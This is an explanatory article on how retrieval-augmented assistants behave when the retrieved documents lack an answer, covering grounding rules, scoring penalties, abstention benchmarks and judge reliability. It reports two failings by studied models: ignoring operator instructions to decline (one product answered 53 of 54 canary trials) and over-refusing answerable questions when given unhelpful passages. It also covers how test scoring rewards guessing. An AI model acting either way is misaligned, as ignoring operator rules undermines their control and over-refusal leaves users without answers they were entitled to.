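|---|---|---|
| References only | "The handbook gives no advice on this." | "The pages I found don't give the date." |
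| Both sources, no label | "Yes, stay at home." | "20 February 2022." |
| Both sources, with a label | "The handbook gives no advice on this. In general, doctors advise staying at home. Ask your manager how to report the absence." | "The pages I found don't give the date. From general knowledge, it was 20 February 2022." |

The unlabelled answer is the worst of the three options for the handbook assistant because it looks like a company rule. Strict grounding is the safest choice for anything the company decides, such as leave, pay and absence. The labelled answer is probably more useful for public facts, though a company may have legal reasons to keep its assistant from giving medical or legal advice at all.

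Strict grounding is too restrictive for the search assistant. The date of a past event won't change, and a capable model is very unlikely to get this one wrong. Labeling an answer as the model's own knowledge is more useful for facts that do change, such as who runs a company, because the user then knows to check whether the answer is still current.

An operator can often choose the right rule by considering whether users want to know what the documents contain or what is true. A lawyer searching a case file for a date wants the date in the file, even if the model learned a different date from news reports.

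### Eighteen questions that the documents didn't answer

Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, measured how often three commercial RAG products answer from their own knowledge. They collected one web page for each of 1,000 short factual questions and uploaded all the pages to each product. Eighteen of the pages turned out not to contain the answer, and the researchers kept those questions as "canaries". Any answer to a canary counts as a violation, even if it is correct.

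They ran every question three times, so each product faced 54 canary trials:

| Product | Underlying model | Told to decline? | Canary trials answered | Correct canary answers | Accuracy when answering, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | Yes | 12 (22.2%) | 6 of 12 | 98.0% |
| Google Gemini | Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | 53 (98.1%) | 33 of 53 | 97.0% |
| CustomGPT.ai | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 9 (16.7%) | 6 of 9 | 97.5% |

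The products' answers were right at least 97% of the time overall, but only 50% to 67% of the time on the canaries. A user would have no reason to expect such a drop. This strongly supports at least labelling answers that don't come from the documents.

This is weaker support for withholding such answers. Together, the products gave 45 correct and 29 wrong answers to the canaries. If they had declined every time, users would have avoided the 29 errors but lost the 45 correct answers. Declining is therefore better only if a wrong answer does more than about one and a half times as much harm as a correct one does good. The paper by do Rosario and colleagues assumes that it does four times as much, which is reasonable for a company's leave policy but perhaps too strict for a pub quiz.

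These were also public facts. A model's training wouldn't help it answer 18 questions about one company's handbook, so nearly all of its answers would be wrong. Although they didn't test this, do Rosario and colleagues expect that products that rarely decline to answer will invent answers when they work from private documents.

One of the study's weaknesses is that all three authors work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells the product that answered the fewest canaries. But they released their logs so that others can check the results, and another product came first on their main score.

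The prompts also differed. The OpenAI and Gemini products received an instruction to rely on the documents and a set phrase for declining. CustomGPT.ai's product never received the part about declining because its platform doesn't accept such an instruction with each request, which the authors discovered only afterwards. This should have made their own product look worse, but it means the three figures don't measure the same thing.

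The sample is small, and three runs of the same question are not three independent tests. Counted by question, the OpenAI and CustomGPT.ai products differ by only one canary, four against three, which could easily be chance. Only Gemini's result is clearly different. Gemini answered in 53 of 54 trials despite the instruction to decline, so an operator who writes a strict rule can't assume that the model will follow it.

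A cautious system can leave users without answers that are in the documents. CustomGPT.ai's product declined 45 canary trials, but it also declined 289 times on questions that the uploaded pages did answer. In 258 of those cases its search returned no citations, so the model may have been right to decline given what it received.

### Passages that suppress a correct answer

The canary study treats answering from memory as the error to avoid. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* starts from the opposite concern, that unhelpful passages can stop a model from giving an answer it knows. The researchers tested two small open models on simple factual questions with short answers, using Chinese questions for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B and English ones for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

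The study calls the unhelpful passages "irrelevant", but most were probably closer to what GroUSE calls related. The researchers used a search engine to choose passages that resembled the question in meaning and wording, to make the test hard. These are the results for Qwen:

| | No passages | Ten passages without the answer | One passage with the answer, nine without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known questions that the model refused | 0% | 35.5% | 0% |
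| Share of its answers that were correct | 41.1% | 16.8% | 86.3% |
| Correct answers and proper refusals, out of all questions | 42.7% | 29.0% | 86.3% |

With ten unhelpful passages, the model refused more than a third of the questions it should have been able to answer from memory, and the answers it did give got worse. Correct answers fell from about 40% of all questions to about 11%, so the model would have done better without the search. Adding one helpful passage to nine unhelpful ones removed the problem.

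When the references hold no answer, whether a refusal is an error depends on whether the system may answer from its own knowledge. A search assistant that may do so fails its user if it declines to give a date the model knows. The operator of a strict handbook assistant wants it to refuse in the same case, so only its wrong answers are errors. A reported over-refusal rate therefore means little unless the researchers state whether the model was allowed to use its own knowledge.

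The study also tries out a way for a system to use both sources. It relies on the model's uncertainty, which the researchers estimate by sampling several answers and comparing them. One of their measures is the share of m sampled answers r₁, …, rₘ that match the most common answer r̄:

Agree(r̄) = (1/m) × Σᵢ 1(rᵢ = r̄)

If 12 of 16 samples give 20 February, the agreement is 0.75. High agreement means low uncertainty. The method then works like this:

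1. Measure the model's uncertainty without any passages. Low uncertainty suggests that the model knows the answer.
2. Measure it again with the passages, and calculate the change, ΔU = U(with passages) − U(without passages).
3. Use thresholds on both numbers to judge whether the answer is available from memory, from the passages or from neither.
4. Answer without the passages or with them, according to that judgment. If the answer seems to be available from neither, apply a further threshold to decide whether to abstain.

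The researchers compared this two-stage method with a simpler one that abstains whenever uncertainty is too high. With ten unhelpful passages, the simpler method made Qwen refuse 77.0% of the questions it should have answered. The two-stage method reduced this to 28.2% and raised the share of correct answers and proper refusals from 43.7% to 52.3%.

This is an improvement, but samples can agree even when the model doesn't know the answer. Given only the rule for birth parents, a model might answer "90 days" to the adoption question in all 16 samples. Its uncertainty would fall sharply once it received the passages, so the method could treat them as having supplied the answer. The study found that models became strongly overconfident when all the passages were unhelpful.

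It is unclear how far the over-refusal result applies to current systems, because both models are small and date from 2024. In the canary study, Gemini 3 Flash had the opposite problem and answered almost every question, regardless of what its search returned.

### What OpenAI's published rules allow

Application developers don't have complete control over a model's behaviour, because the company that trains it teaches it to follow certain rules first. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) puts OpenAI's own fixed rules first, then the application developer's instructions, then users' requests. Under this ranking, a model should obey the developer unless one of OpenAI's fixed rules forbids it.

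A developer would clearly have the authority to instruct a model to answer only from the company handbook. If an employee then typed "Forget the handbook and tell me what you think", the model should still follow the developer's instruction. Retrieved text has no authority of its own by default, so a handbook page that read "Assistants may answer from general knowledge" wouldn't change that instruction either.

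OpenAI justifies giving developers this latitude partly by arguing that those who restrict their users too much are likely to lose them to competitors. That argument is weaker for a handbook assistant, because employees can't switch to a competitor for answers about their own company's handbook, so they depend more on the operator to choose a sensible rule.

OpenAI has since revised the document. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". A larger revision followed on 29 October. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces that the guidance now follows five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises honesty and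 transparency as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Developers still direct their applications within OpenAI's limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

These principles seem compatible with both strict grounding and labelled answers from memory. They fit poorly with the flu reply, in which the app attached citations about health insurance to advice from its training. Those citations misrepresent the source of the advice, and would do so even if the operator had permitted the app to use general knowledge.

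The Spec describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version that its released models did not yet fully match it. OpenAI's product gave 12 canary answers despite an instruction to decline, which is the kind of gap an operator should test for. The instruction should also be specific. "Use the handbook" leaves it unclear whether the model may use its own knowledge when the handbook has no answer. A clearer instruction, and one a tester can check, is "Answer questions about company policy only from the handbook; for public law, you may use general knowledge if you label it."

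## How should the responses be scored?

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of questions that a system answers correctly. A correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that guessing therefore beats abstaining whenever there is any chance of being right, because a guess with probability p of being correct earns p points on average.

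The proof doesn't depend on how the system works, so it also applies to RAG. When the search misses the adoption policy, a model that always replies "90 days" will be right at some companies and so outscore a model that declines, which gets zero at all of them. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular evaluations of language models and found that nine mark responses as either right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Developers who choose models by such scores will tend to choose ones that guess.

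Tests with unanswerable questions usually give a point for declining them, as SQuAD 2.0 does. This helps, but it still rewards guessing too often. Suppose a system estimates a 30% chance that its references hold no answer, a 40% chance that they hold one and the system gets it right, and a 30% chance that they hold one and the system gets it wrong. Declining earns 0.3 points on average and answering 0.4, so the system scores higher by answering, even though it will fail 60% of the time.

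### A penalty for wrong answers

A scorer can make guessing costly by deducting k points for each wrong answer. A correct answer still earns 1 point and an abstention 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, it earns on average:

p − k(1 − p)

Answering pays if this is at least 0, the score for abstaining:

p − k + kp ≥ 0

p(1 + k) ≥ k

p ≥ k / (k + 1)

For k = 4, the threshold is 4/5, so a system should answer only if it is at least 80% sure. For k = 1 the threshold is 50%, and for k = 9 it is 90%. Plain accuracy is the case k = 0, where the threshold is zero.

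Kalai and colleagues start from a threshold t and set the penalty at t/(1 − t). (For t = 0.75 their paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) They want tests to state the threshold in the instructions, as some school exams do, so that a model can adjust how much risk it takes. Do Rosario and colleagues, who use k = 4, don't disclose the scoring rule to the products because they want to measure each product's ordinary behaviour. Stating the threshold seems fairer for comparing models, since they can't otherwise take the size of the penalty into account. For a company buying a handbook assistant, a test that doesn't state the threshold is more informative, since employees won't include one in their questions.

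Do Rosario and colleagues also deduct 4 points for a correct answer if the documents don't contain it. In effect, p becomes the chance that an answer is both correct and supported. This deduction lowered the Gemini product's average from about 0.85 to 0.79 points per question. The deduction suits only a system that must answer strictly from its documents.

The choice of k can decide which system wins. Imagine a test with 100 questions, 30 of them unanswerable, and two systems with these results:

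| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, correct | 66 | 48 |
| Answerable, wrong | 4 | 2 |
| Answerable, declined | 0 | 20 |
| Unanswerable, answered | 12 | 5 |
| Unanswerable, declined | 18 | 25 |

Any answer to an unanswerable question counts as wrong, so A has 16 wrong answers and B has 7. Their scores at different penalties are:

| k | Confidence needed to answer | System A (66 − 16k) | System B (48 − 7k) |
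|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 66 | 48 |
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 41 |
| 2 | 67% | 34 | 34 |
| 4 | 80% | 2 | 20 |
| 9 | 90% | −78 | −15 |

The ranking of the two systems reverses at k = 2, because B gives 9 fewer wrong answers than A but also 18 fewer correct ones. B's caution is therefore worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as a correct one does good. At k = 9, a program that declined every question would score 0 and beat both.

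Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical for a general test to match the penalty for an error to the harm it causes, because that harm varies between uses. A company testing its own leave assistant can at least estimate the harm. Anyone publishing a ranking for other people should report scores at several values of k.

### Why one number is not enough

Suppose a third system, C, answers 60 of the answerable questions correctly and declines the other 10. It also answers 10 of the 30 unanswerable ones. At k = 4 it scores 20, the same as B, but the two behave differently:

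| | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions it declines | 83% | 67% |
| Answerable questions it declines (over-refusal) | 29% | 14% |

Their tie also depends on the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. If only 10 of the 100 questions were unanswerable and each system kept the same rates, C would lead with 64 points to B's 45. If 60 were unanswerable, B would lead with −17 points to C's −46. A company whose handbook has few gaps could therefore choose the wrong system from a test with many unanswerable questions. The two rates in the table don't depend on the mix, because each covers only one kind of question.

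A report needs to give both how often a system fails to refuse when it should and how often it refuses when it should answer. On the simpler RefusalBench test, Muhamed and colleagues found that GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3% of the cases it should have refused, but it also refused 62.8% of the cases it should have answered. The report also needs to give the accuracy of the system's answers, because the two rates only measure whether it answered.

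Thakur and colleagues report all three aspects for DeclineCraft, but they also combine the first two into a "balanced F1" score. If a is the share of answerable questions that a system attempts and c is the share of unanswerable questions that it correctly declines, their formula simplifies to:

Balanced F1 = 2a / (2 + a − c)

System A has a balanced F1 of 0.83, C has 0.78 and B has 0.76, so A ranks first on this measure despite ranking last at k = 4. The formula ignores whether the attempted answers are correct. It also favours answering, since a program that answers everything scores 0.67 and one that declines everything scores 0. Balanced F1 is therefore a poor basis for choosing a system when wrong answers do serious harm.

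### What GroUSE measures

A system can decline correctly and still give a bad response, for instance by adding parking rules. Muller and colleagues designed GroUSE's six metrics to catch seven kinds of failure, which might look like this in the leave example:

| Failure | Example | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| The answer includes irrelevant information | "60 days. Parking permits expire every January." | Answer relevancy |
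| The response answers although the references hold no answer | "90 days", from the rule for birth parents | Negative rejection |
| The answer leaves out relevant information | It gives the 60 days for one office but not the 45 for the other | Completeness |
| The response declines although the references hold an answer | "The references give no figure", when they state 60 days | Positive acceptance |
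| The response declines correctly but adds unrelated information | It declines, then describes the parking levels | Usefulness |
| A citation is missing or wrong | "60 days", with a citation to the rule about notice | Faithfulness |
| The response distorts a fact or makes an unsupported claim | "Parents receive 90 days", without the word "birth" | Faithfulness |

Answer relevancy and completeness range from 1 to 5, and the other four metrics are either 0 or 1. Some metrics don't apply in every situation. Completeness, for example, measures how much of the relevant information in the references appears in the response, so it means nothing when the references hold no answer. GroUSE leaves such scores blank:

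| | References hold an answer; response answers | References hold an answer; response declines | References hold no answer; response answers | References hold no answer; response declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer relevancy | 1 to 5 | Blank | 1 to 5 | Blank |
| Completeness | 1 to 5 | 1 | Blank | Blank |
| Usefulness | Blank | If it adds information | Blank | If it adds information |
| Faithfulness | 0 or 1 | If it adds information | 0 or 1 | If it adds information |
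| Positive acceptance | 1 | 0 | Blank | Blank |
| Negative rejection | Blank | Blank | 0 | 1 |

A blank score must not count as zero, or a correct refusal would lose marks for having no relevant answer. Averaging the remaining scores can also hide a failure. An unsupported answer of "90 days" could get 5 out of 5 for answer relevancy, because the judge model is instructed to ignore whether the answer is true. The failure appears in the negative rejection and faithfulness scores, so a report should list those separately.

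The scoring program first has the judge score answer relevancy and completeness. It then uses any blank scores to work out whether the response declined and whether the references held an answer, which lets it score positive acceptance and negative rejection without asking the judge about them directly. This saves calls to the judge, but one mistaken blank can also make the acceptance or rejection score wrong.

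### What counts as abstaining?

The scoring methods above all require a decision about whether a response abstained, and test designers draw the line in different places. Suppose an assistant has the related references and replies:

> "The references don't state how much leave adoptive parents get. Birth parents receive 90 days (passage 1), so adoptive parents most likely get the same."

**AbstentionBench** would probably count this as a correct abstention, because the response says that the information is missing and presents the 90 days as a guess. The benchmark's definition of abstention includes responses that express uncertainty, add caveats or give partial answers. Its instructions to the judge even accept an approximate answer with a disclaimer for questions whose answers change over time.

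**DeclineCraft** would count the leave response as an attempted answer, and so as a failure. Thakur and colleagues give their judge a nearly identical example, with "answer" as the correct label. In it, a response states that the context lacks a monster's attack cooldown, gives the figure for a similar monster and adds that the first "most likely shares it". Without the guess at the end, the leave response would count as an abstention, because the judge's instructions allow background facts.

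In **RefusalBench**, Muhamed and colleagues tell models to refuse by writing only a code for the reason, such as the one for missing information. The judge's instructions don't explain how to label a refusal without a code, so this response might count as an answer. If the response had begun with the right code, the judge would probably have accepted the refusal, since it is told to look for codes even among other text. With the wrong code, the response would have failed, even though the employee would have received the same information.

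**GroUSE** would give the response mixed scores. Muller and colleagues count a response as declining if it states that no document answers the question, whatever it adds afterwards, so this one would get 1 for negative rejection. It would probably also get 1 for usefulness, because the 90 days are related to the question, and probably 0 for faithfulness, because no passage supports the guess about adoptive parents.

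So the same response could count as a success, a failure or something in between. DeclineCraft's rule best reflects the danger to the employee, who may plan around 90 days despite the words "most likely". GroUSE's separate scores are more useful for fixing the system, because they show that it identified the missing information but then gave an answer the references didn't support.

Premise denials cause a similar disagreement. AbstentionBench's judge accepts "Leopards don't have wings" as an abstention when a question assumes they do. This is reasonable when the premise is plainly false, but the same rule might also credit a model for denying that copper horse armor exists, and DeclineCraft counts that denial as a failure.

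Thakur and colleagues measured how much this choice matters by rescoring their results with premise denials counted as abstentions. With one search, the average rate of correct abstention rose from 56.4% to 70.2%. Cohere's Command A was far ahead of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models when denials didn't count, by 69.7% to 35.1%, but they were almost level when denials did, at 72.0% and 73.9%.

The choice also changed two of the study's conclusions. Under the strict rule, turning on extended reasoning without retrieval lowered correct abstention by 14 percentage points on average, and newer models did no better than older ones. Under the lenient rule, the effect of reasoning disappeared and newer models appeared to do better. A claim that models are getting better or worse at abstaining therefore needs to include the definition used. The finding that a single search raises correct abstention held under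 both rules.

### How reliable are judge models?

Even a clear rule is useful only if the judge model applies it correctly. GroUSE tests this with 144 prepared responses, each with an acceptable range of scores for every metric. In 2024, GPT-4 passed 95% of the tests, GPT-4o 86% and Meta's Llama-3 70B 79%. People passed 96%. These models are now old, so the figures are mainly useful for showing what kinds of mistakes a judge can make.

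The percentages are averages over the six metrics, so they are higher than the share of responses that a judge graded entirely correctly. GPT-4 gave an acceptable completeness score on only 88.9% of the tests, so it got all six metrics right on at most 88.9%. The tests also cover just nine questions and concentrate on extreme cases, as Muller and colleagues acknowledge, so they provide little evidence of how judges grade middling answers.

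GPT-4's prompt also included a model answer alongside the response to grade, which a judge of live responses wouldn't have. In a separate comparison, removing the model answer reduced the overall pass rate from 92.6% to 71.8%. Nearly all of the loss was in positive acceptance and negative rejection, which both fell from 92.4% to 31.3%. So without a model answer, GPT-4 was very poor at telling whether a system should have declined. An operator who uses a judge to monitor real leave questions, where nobody has written a model answer, should check that ability separately.

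A judge can rank most responses in roughly the right order and still give the wrong score to a perfect answer or a clear failure. People often validate a cheaper judge by measuring how closely its grades correlate with those of a stronger one, which can miss these errors. Prometheus 2 7B, a model built for grading, and a small Llama-3 model that Muller and colleagues trained on GPT-4's grades correlated similarly with GPT-4. But Prometheus passed 52.8% of the GroUSE tests, while the Llama model passed 81.4%. The Llama model still passed only 52.8% of the faithfulness tests.

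Muller and colleagues also found faults in two popular grading tools, RAGAS and DeepEval. Both measure faithfulness and answer relevancy, but neither checks for questions whose references hold no answer. To estimate relevancy, RAGAS has a language model write questions that the response might be answering, then measures how similar they are to the original question. It gave 0.72 to an entirely relevant response explaining why the Pantheon's dome is so solid, while human graders expected 1.0.

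In another case, a response about Pluto and Neptune included accurate but unrequested facts. RAGAS lowered the response's faithfulness score to 0.75, although irrelevant facts should affect only relevancy. DeepEval defines faithfulness similarly but got quite different results, which Muller and colleagues attribute to the wording of its prompts. Two scores are therefore not necessarily comparable just because their metrics share a name.

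More recent studies have checked their own judges. Thakur and colleagues had three people label 70 DeclineCraft responses as abstentions, premise denials or answers. The judge, Google's Gemma 4 26B, matched the majority label on 96% of them. It agreed with individual labelers more than they agreed with one another (Cohen's kappa of 0.74 versus 0.57). Most of the disagreements involved responses that first declined and then denied that the item existed.

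*AbstentionBench* uses a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, as its judge. The judge was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample. Its prompt includes a label for whether the question calls for abstention, with a warning that the label may be wrong. The label could still bias how the judge reads an ambiguous response.

An error rate of 12% can distort comparisons even if the mistakes are random. If a judge mislabels 12% of abstentions and 12% of answers, a system that abstains 90% of the time will appear to do so about 80% of the time (0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.12). A system that abstains half the time will still appear to abstain half the time, so the measured gap between the two shrinks from 40 points to about 30. Mistakes that affect one system more than another are worse, because they can reverse a ranking. For example, a judge that counts "most likely the same" as an abstention will favour systems that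 often add such guesses.

Using several models as judges reduces the influence of any one model's habits. Do Rosario and colleagues used one judge from each of three companies and took the majority verdict, and the three agreed on 98.9% of responses. But a separate model had already sorted the responses into attempts and abstentions, so the judges only had to compare short factual answers with a known correct one. That is much easier than deciding whether a response hints at an answer.

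By first running the whole scoring process on 107 difficult questions, do Rosario and colleagues discovered that the sorting model was failing without any warning. If they had not caught this, the backup rule would have counted every abstention as a wrong answer, changing its score from 0 to −4.

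## Do related references mislead systems more than off-topic ones?

They usually do, but related passages differ a lot in how much harm they do, and some do hardly any.

### Measuring how distracting a passage is

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, give a model a question and a single passage that doesn't answer it. The prompt tells the model to rely on the passage, not on its own knowledge, and to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage lacks the answer. The distracting effect of passage p for question q is the probability that the model replies with anything else:

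DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of replying "NO-RESPONSE" to the leave question after reading the rule for birth parents, and a 95% chance after reading about parking. The two passages would score 0.70 and 0.05.

The score counts every reply other than "NO-RESPONSE", even a correct answer from the model's memory. It also rises when a model fails to follow the instruction, as the smallest Falcon model often did. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use it mainly to compare passages for the same question.

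They collected passages from two kinds of search and had a language model write four more kinds. Applied to the leave example, these might look like this:

| Kind of passage | How the researchers obtain it | Possible passage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard search | Take the highest-ranked passage that lacks the answer | "Birth parents receive 90 days of paid leave." |
| Answer-skewed search | Subtract the correct answer's vector from the question's vector, then search | "Parents may request flexible hours." |
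| Related topic | Write about a closely related subject | "Foster parents receive 20 days of leave." |
| Hypothetical | Give a different answer for an imagined situation | "If the company moved abroad, adoptive parents would get 200 days." |
| Negation | Mention a wrong answer and deny it | "It is a myth that adoptive parents get 30 days." |
| Modal statement | Give a wrong answer with a disclaimer | "Adoptive parents may get 90 days, but this is uncertain." |

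They ran both searches with and without a reranker, a second model that reorders the results by relevance. They also removed any passage that stated or implied the correct answer.

Standard search returned some of the most distracting passages, especially with reranking. Among the written passages, modal statements were the most distracting on average and related-topic passages the least. This ranking was similar across seven open models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, although the smallest models were the easiest to distract. The same passages tended to distract different models.

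The low rank of related-topic passages is surprising. The paper's example pairs the question "When was Abraham Lincoln born?" with a passage giving the birth date of his son, Robert Todd Lincoln. The passage has the right surname and a date of birth, but it plainly names someone else, and models seem to detect this fairly often.

A passage about exactly the right subject is more likely to mislead a system. One question asks when the anime series *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network (April 2005). The search found a passage about episodes with a new English dub, which the channel began showing on 29 September 2007. The passage has the right show and channel, and only the word "first" in the question rules out its date. All seven models gave this passage the maximum score of 1.0. By analogy, "In 2019, adoptive parents received 45 days" may be more misleading than the rule for birth parents,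 because only the year is wrong.

The study has no separate category for off-topic passages, but one preliminary test retrieved some. When the researchers doubled the weight of the subtracted answer in the skewed search, the results became less relevant to the question, and some were completely unrelated. The average distracting effect was then only 0.08, or 0.19 with a different version of the formula.

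The score also predicts how much a distracting passage lowers accuracy when the answer is present. Amiraz and colleagues paired a passage containing the answer with a distracting one. Distracting passages scoring below 0.2 lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the model, while those scoring above 0.8 lowered it by 5.9 to 11.5 points. Even the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 81.1% to 75.2% with the higher-scoring passages.

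### Better search can leave harder failures

With every search method, passages near the top of the results were more distracting than those further down, and reranking made the top five even more distracting. Amiraz and colleagues argue that a passage without the answer ranks high because something in it misleads the search system, and that the same thing may also mislead the model.

A better search engine is more likely to find the adoption policy if the handbook contains one. If the handbook doesn't, the engine returns the most convincing substitute, whereas a poor engine might return the parking rules, which the model could easily reject. Better search should therefore reduce failures on questions that the documents answer, but it may make failures on unanswerable questions harder to avoid.

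DeclineCraft, the *Minecraft* test, shows a similar pattern. Thakur and colleagues ran 12 models with several search methods, always supplying five passages. These are the averages for three of the methods:

| Search method | Correct abstention on unanswerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords only | 59.4% | 65.7% |
| Keywords and embeddings | 54.7% | 70.1% |
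| The same, with query rewriting and reranking | 49.8% | 71.4% |

Each time accuracy improved, correct abstention fell in all 12 models. But most of the differences for individual models were not statistically significant, and the study did not measure how distracting the passages were.

Adding embeddings to keyword search is still worthwhile for most systems. If a correct answer and a correct abstention count equally, it helps unless nearly half of the questions are unanswerable. Rewriting and reranking help only if fewer than about a fifth are.

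Thakur and colleagues also measured the effect of the scenarios that steer DeclineCraft's searches towards familiar pages. They reran 10 models using the question alone as both the search query and the model's input. Correct abstention rose for every model, from 50.9% to 57.4% on average. The models attempted almost the same share of answerable questions as before, so they hadn't simply become more cautious.

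The test can't show whether the models benefited from different search results or from a shorter prompt. It also doesn't compare related passages with off-topic ones, because a bare question about copper horse armor would probably still bring up pages about other horse armor.

### Earlier findings on random passages

*The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) brought the distinction between distracting and random passages to prominence. In its example, the question asks for the color of Napoleon's horse, and a distracting passage gives the color of his first wife's horse, which is closely related but doesn't answer the question. In the paper's tests, high-ranking passages without the answer lowered accuracy, while random passages from Wikipedia raised it by up to 35%.

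That second result attracted attention because it suggested that useless text could help a model, but it has not held up well. In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) reproduced it under the original conditions, with older models, a request for answers of at most five tokens (words or pieces of words) and responses cut off after 15. They then tried newer models, the models' normal chat format and a limit of 100 tokens. The benefit vanished for several of the newer models and became much weaker for Llama 3. Cut-off or malformed responses explained much of the original effect.

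So there is little reason to add off-topic text, such as parking rules, to a prompt on purpose. But random passages can still do less harm than related ones, even if they don't help. Both studies also focused on prompts that included a passage with the answer, so they mainly tested whether a model can find the answer among other text.

*Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations* (2024) is closer to the case where the answer is missing. It tested six models on four question sets, three of them scientific, and removed, replaced or added to each question's passages. Replacing the original passages with random ones, or adding random ones to them, consistently improved abstention. An obviously useless passage may make it easier to detect that the answer is missing. Some of the improvement could also come from general caution, since unhelpful passages can make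 a model refuse questions it could answer from memory.

### Error rates with insufficient references

The 115 hand-labelled cases in *Sufficient Context* show how often models err when related references fall short. Joren and colleagues made these cases difficult by including closely related information even when it didn't settle the question. The references were sufficient in 63 cases and insufficient in 52. Five models from 2024 responded as follows:

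| Model | Wrong, sufficient references | Wrong, insufficient references | Declined, insufficient references | Correct, insufficient references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 19.2% | 73.1% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% | 9.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% | 9.6% |

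Every model declined at least half of the insufficient cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never answered wrongly when the references were sufficient, but it gave wrong answers in more than a third of the insufficient cases. GPT-4o's error rate was about the same in both conditions. With only 52 cases, each one accounts for about 2 percentage points, so the small differences mean little.

*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, by two of the same researchers (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), reports a more dramatic difference: Gemma answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly with no passages at all and 66.1% with insufficient ones. This comparison probably exaggerates the harm that passages do, because questions whose searches fail may be harder than average. A fairer test would compare the same questions with and without the insufficient passages.

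Joren and colleagues also found that models abstained less once they received passages. Claude's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. These drops are not necessarily a fault. Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers may change over time. The supplied web pages were sufficient for 77.4% of those questions, so a well-behaved model should have stopped abstaining on most of them.

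Insufficient references can also help. On the larger question sets, the leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions whose references were insufficient. They had learned some of the answers in training and probably guessed others, but sometimes the references supplied a fact they lacked. One question was which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the series *Married... with Children*. The references list the film's actresses but not their roles in the series. A model that has learned about the series in training can use the list to work out the answer.

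These figures measure how models respond to mostly related references. The study had no matched off-topic condition, so it can't establish whether off-topic references would have misled the models less.

### Why related references mislead

The explanation with the most direct evidence is that related references often contain something that looks like the answer. In the 2018 test by Rajpurkar and colleagues, wrong answers often matched the decoy. Amiraz and colleagues report similar errors. One question asks which movie has the song "On the Road Again", and the correct passage names *Honeysuckle Rose*. A second passage calls the song's connection to *Smokey and the Bandit II* a popular misconception, but a small Falcon model still gave that movie as its answer.

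A candidate answer of the right type isn't enough to mislead models, since the birth date of Lincoln's son would otherwise distract them more than it does. The candidate probably also has to seem connected to the subject of the question. A direct test would keep the subject the same and remove only the candidate, for example by changing "Birth parents receive 90 days of paid leave" to "Birth parents receive paid leave". If models then declined to answer much more often, that would show the number had been misleading them.

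A second explanation is that models treat a match in subject as a sign that a passage supports an answer. The evidence for this is older and less direct. In *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020) gave Google's BERT fill-in-the-blank questions, each with a passage that was about a different subject but contained a plausible wrong answer of the right type. BERT's accuracy fell by half a percentage point when a marker separated the passage from the question, but by 12.4 points when the two ran together.

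BERT had learned in training to classify whether one piece of text follows another. It classified only 10% to 14% of the misleading passages as following the question, compared with about 90% of the passages from a search engine. Passages that it rated as more likely to follow the question tended to change its prediction more. This is consistent with the idea that models give less weight to text that seems unrelated, but it is only a correlation, and BERT had no option to abstain.

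Joren and colleagues tentatively suggest that any context at all may make a model more confident. This can't be the whole explanation, since random passages improved abstention in the science study. On DeclineCraft, too, models declined far more of the unanswerable questions with five passages than with none. The results may differ partly because the models abstained at different rates without passages. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every FreshQA question, so its rate could only fall, while most models on DeclineCraft rarely abstained.

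Training may also push models towards answering. Kalai and colleagues showed that scoring rewards guessing when it gives no credit for "I don't know". Chen and colleagues add that if a model is trained to abstain based on whether its answers are right, it learns which questions it can answer, not how to judge the passages it is given. A model that can answer from memory is rewarded for doing so even when the passages don't support the answer. These arguments help explain why models answer when they shouldn't, but not why a rule for birth parents would mislead a model more than a parking rule, unless the model also needs a plausible candidate answer before it will guess.

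### Does the model register the gap?

A model might answer "90 days" because it fails to detect that the references lack the answer, or it might detect this and answer anyway. Researchers have looked for signs of such detection in the numbers a model computes while it processes text.

In one such test, from *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (2023), researchers gave each model 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions with their passages. They trained a simple classifier to predict answerability from the model's final-layer vector for the first token of its response. For comparison, they trained another classifier on the model's initial representation of the text, which shouldn't contain this information. The study found signs of answerability in the later vectors, even though the models tended to be overconfident.

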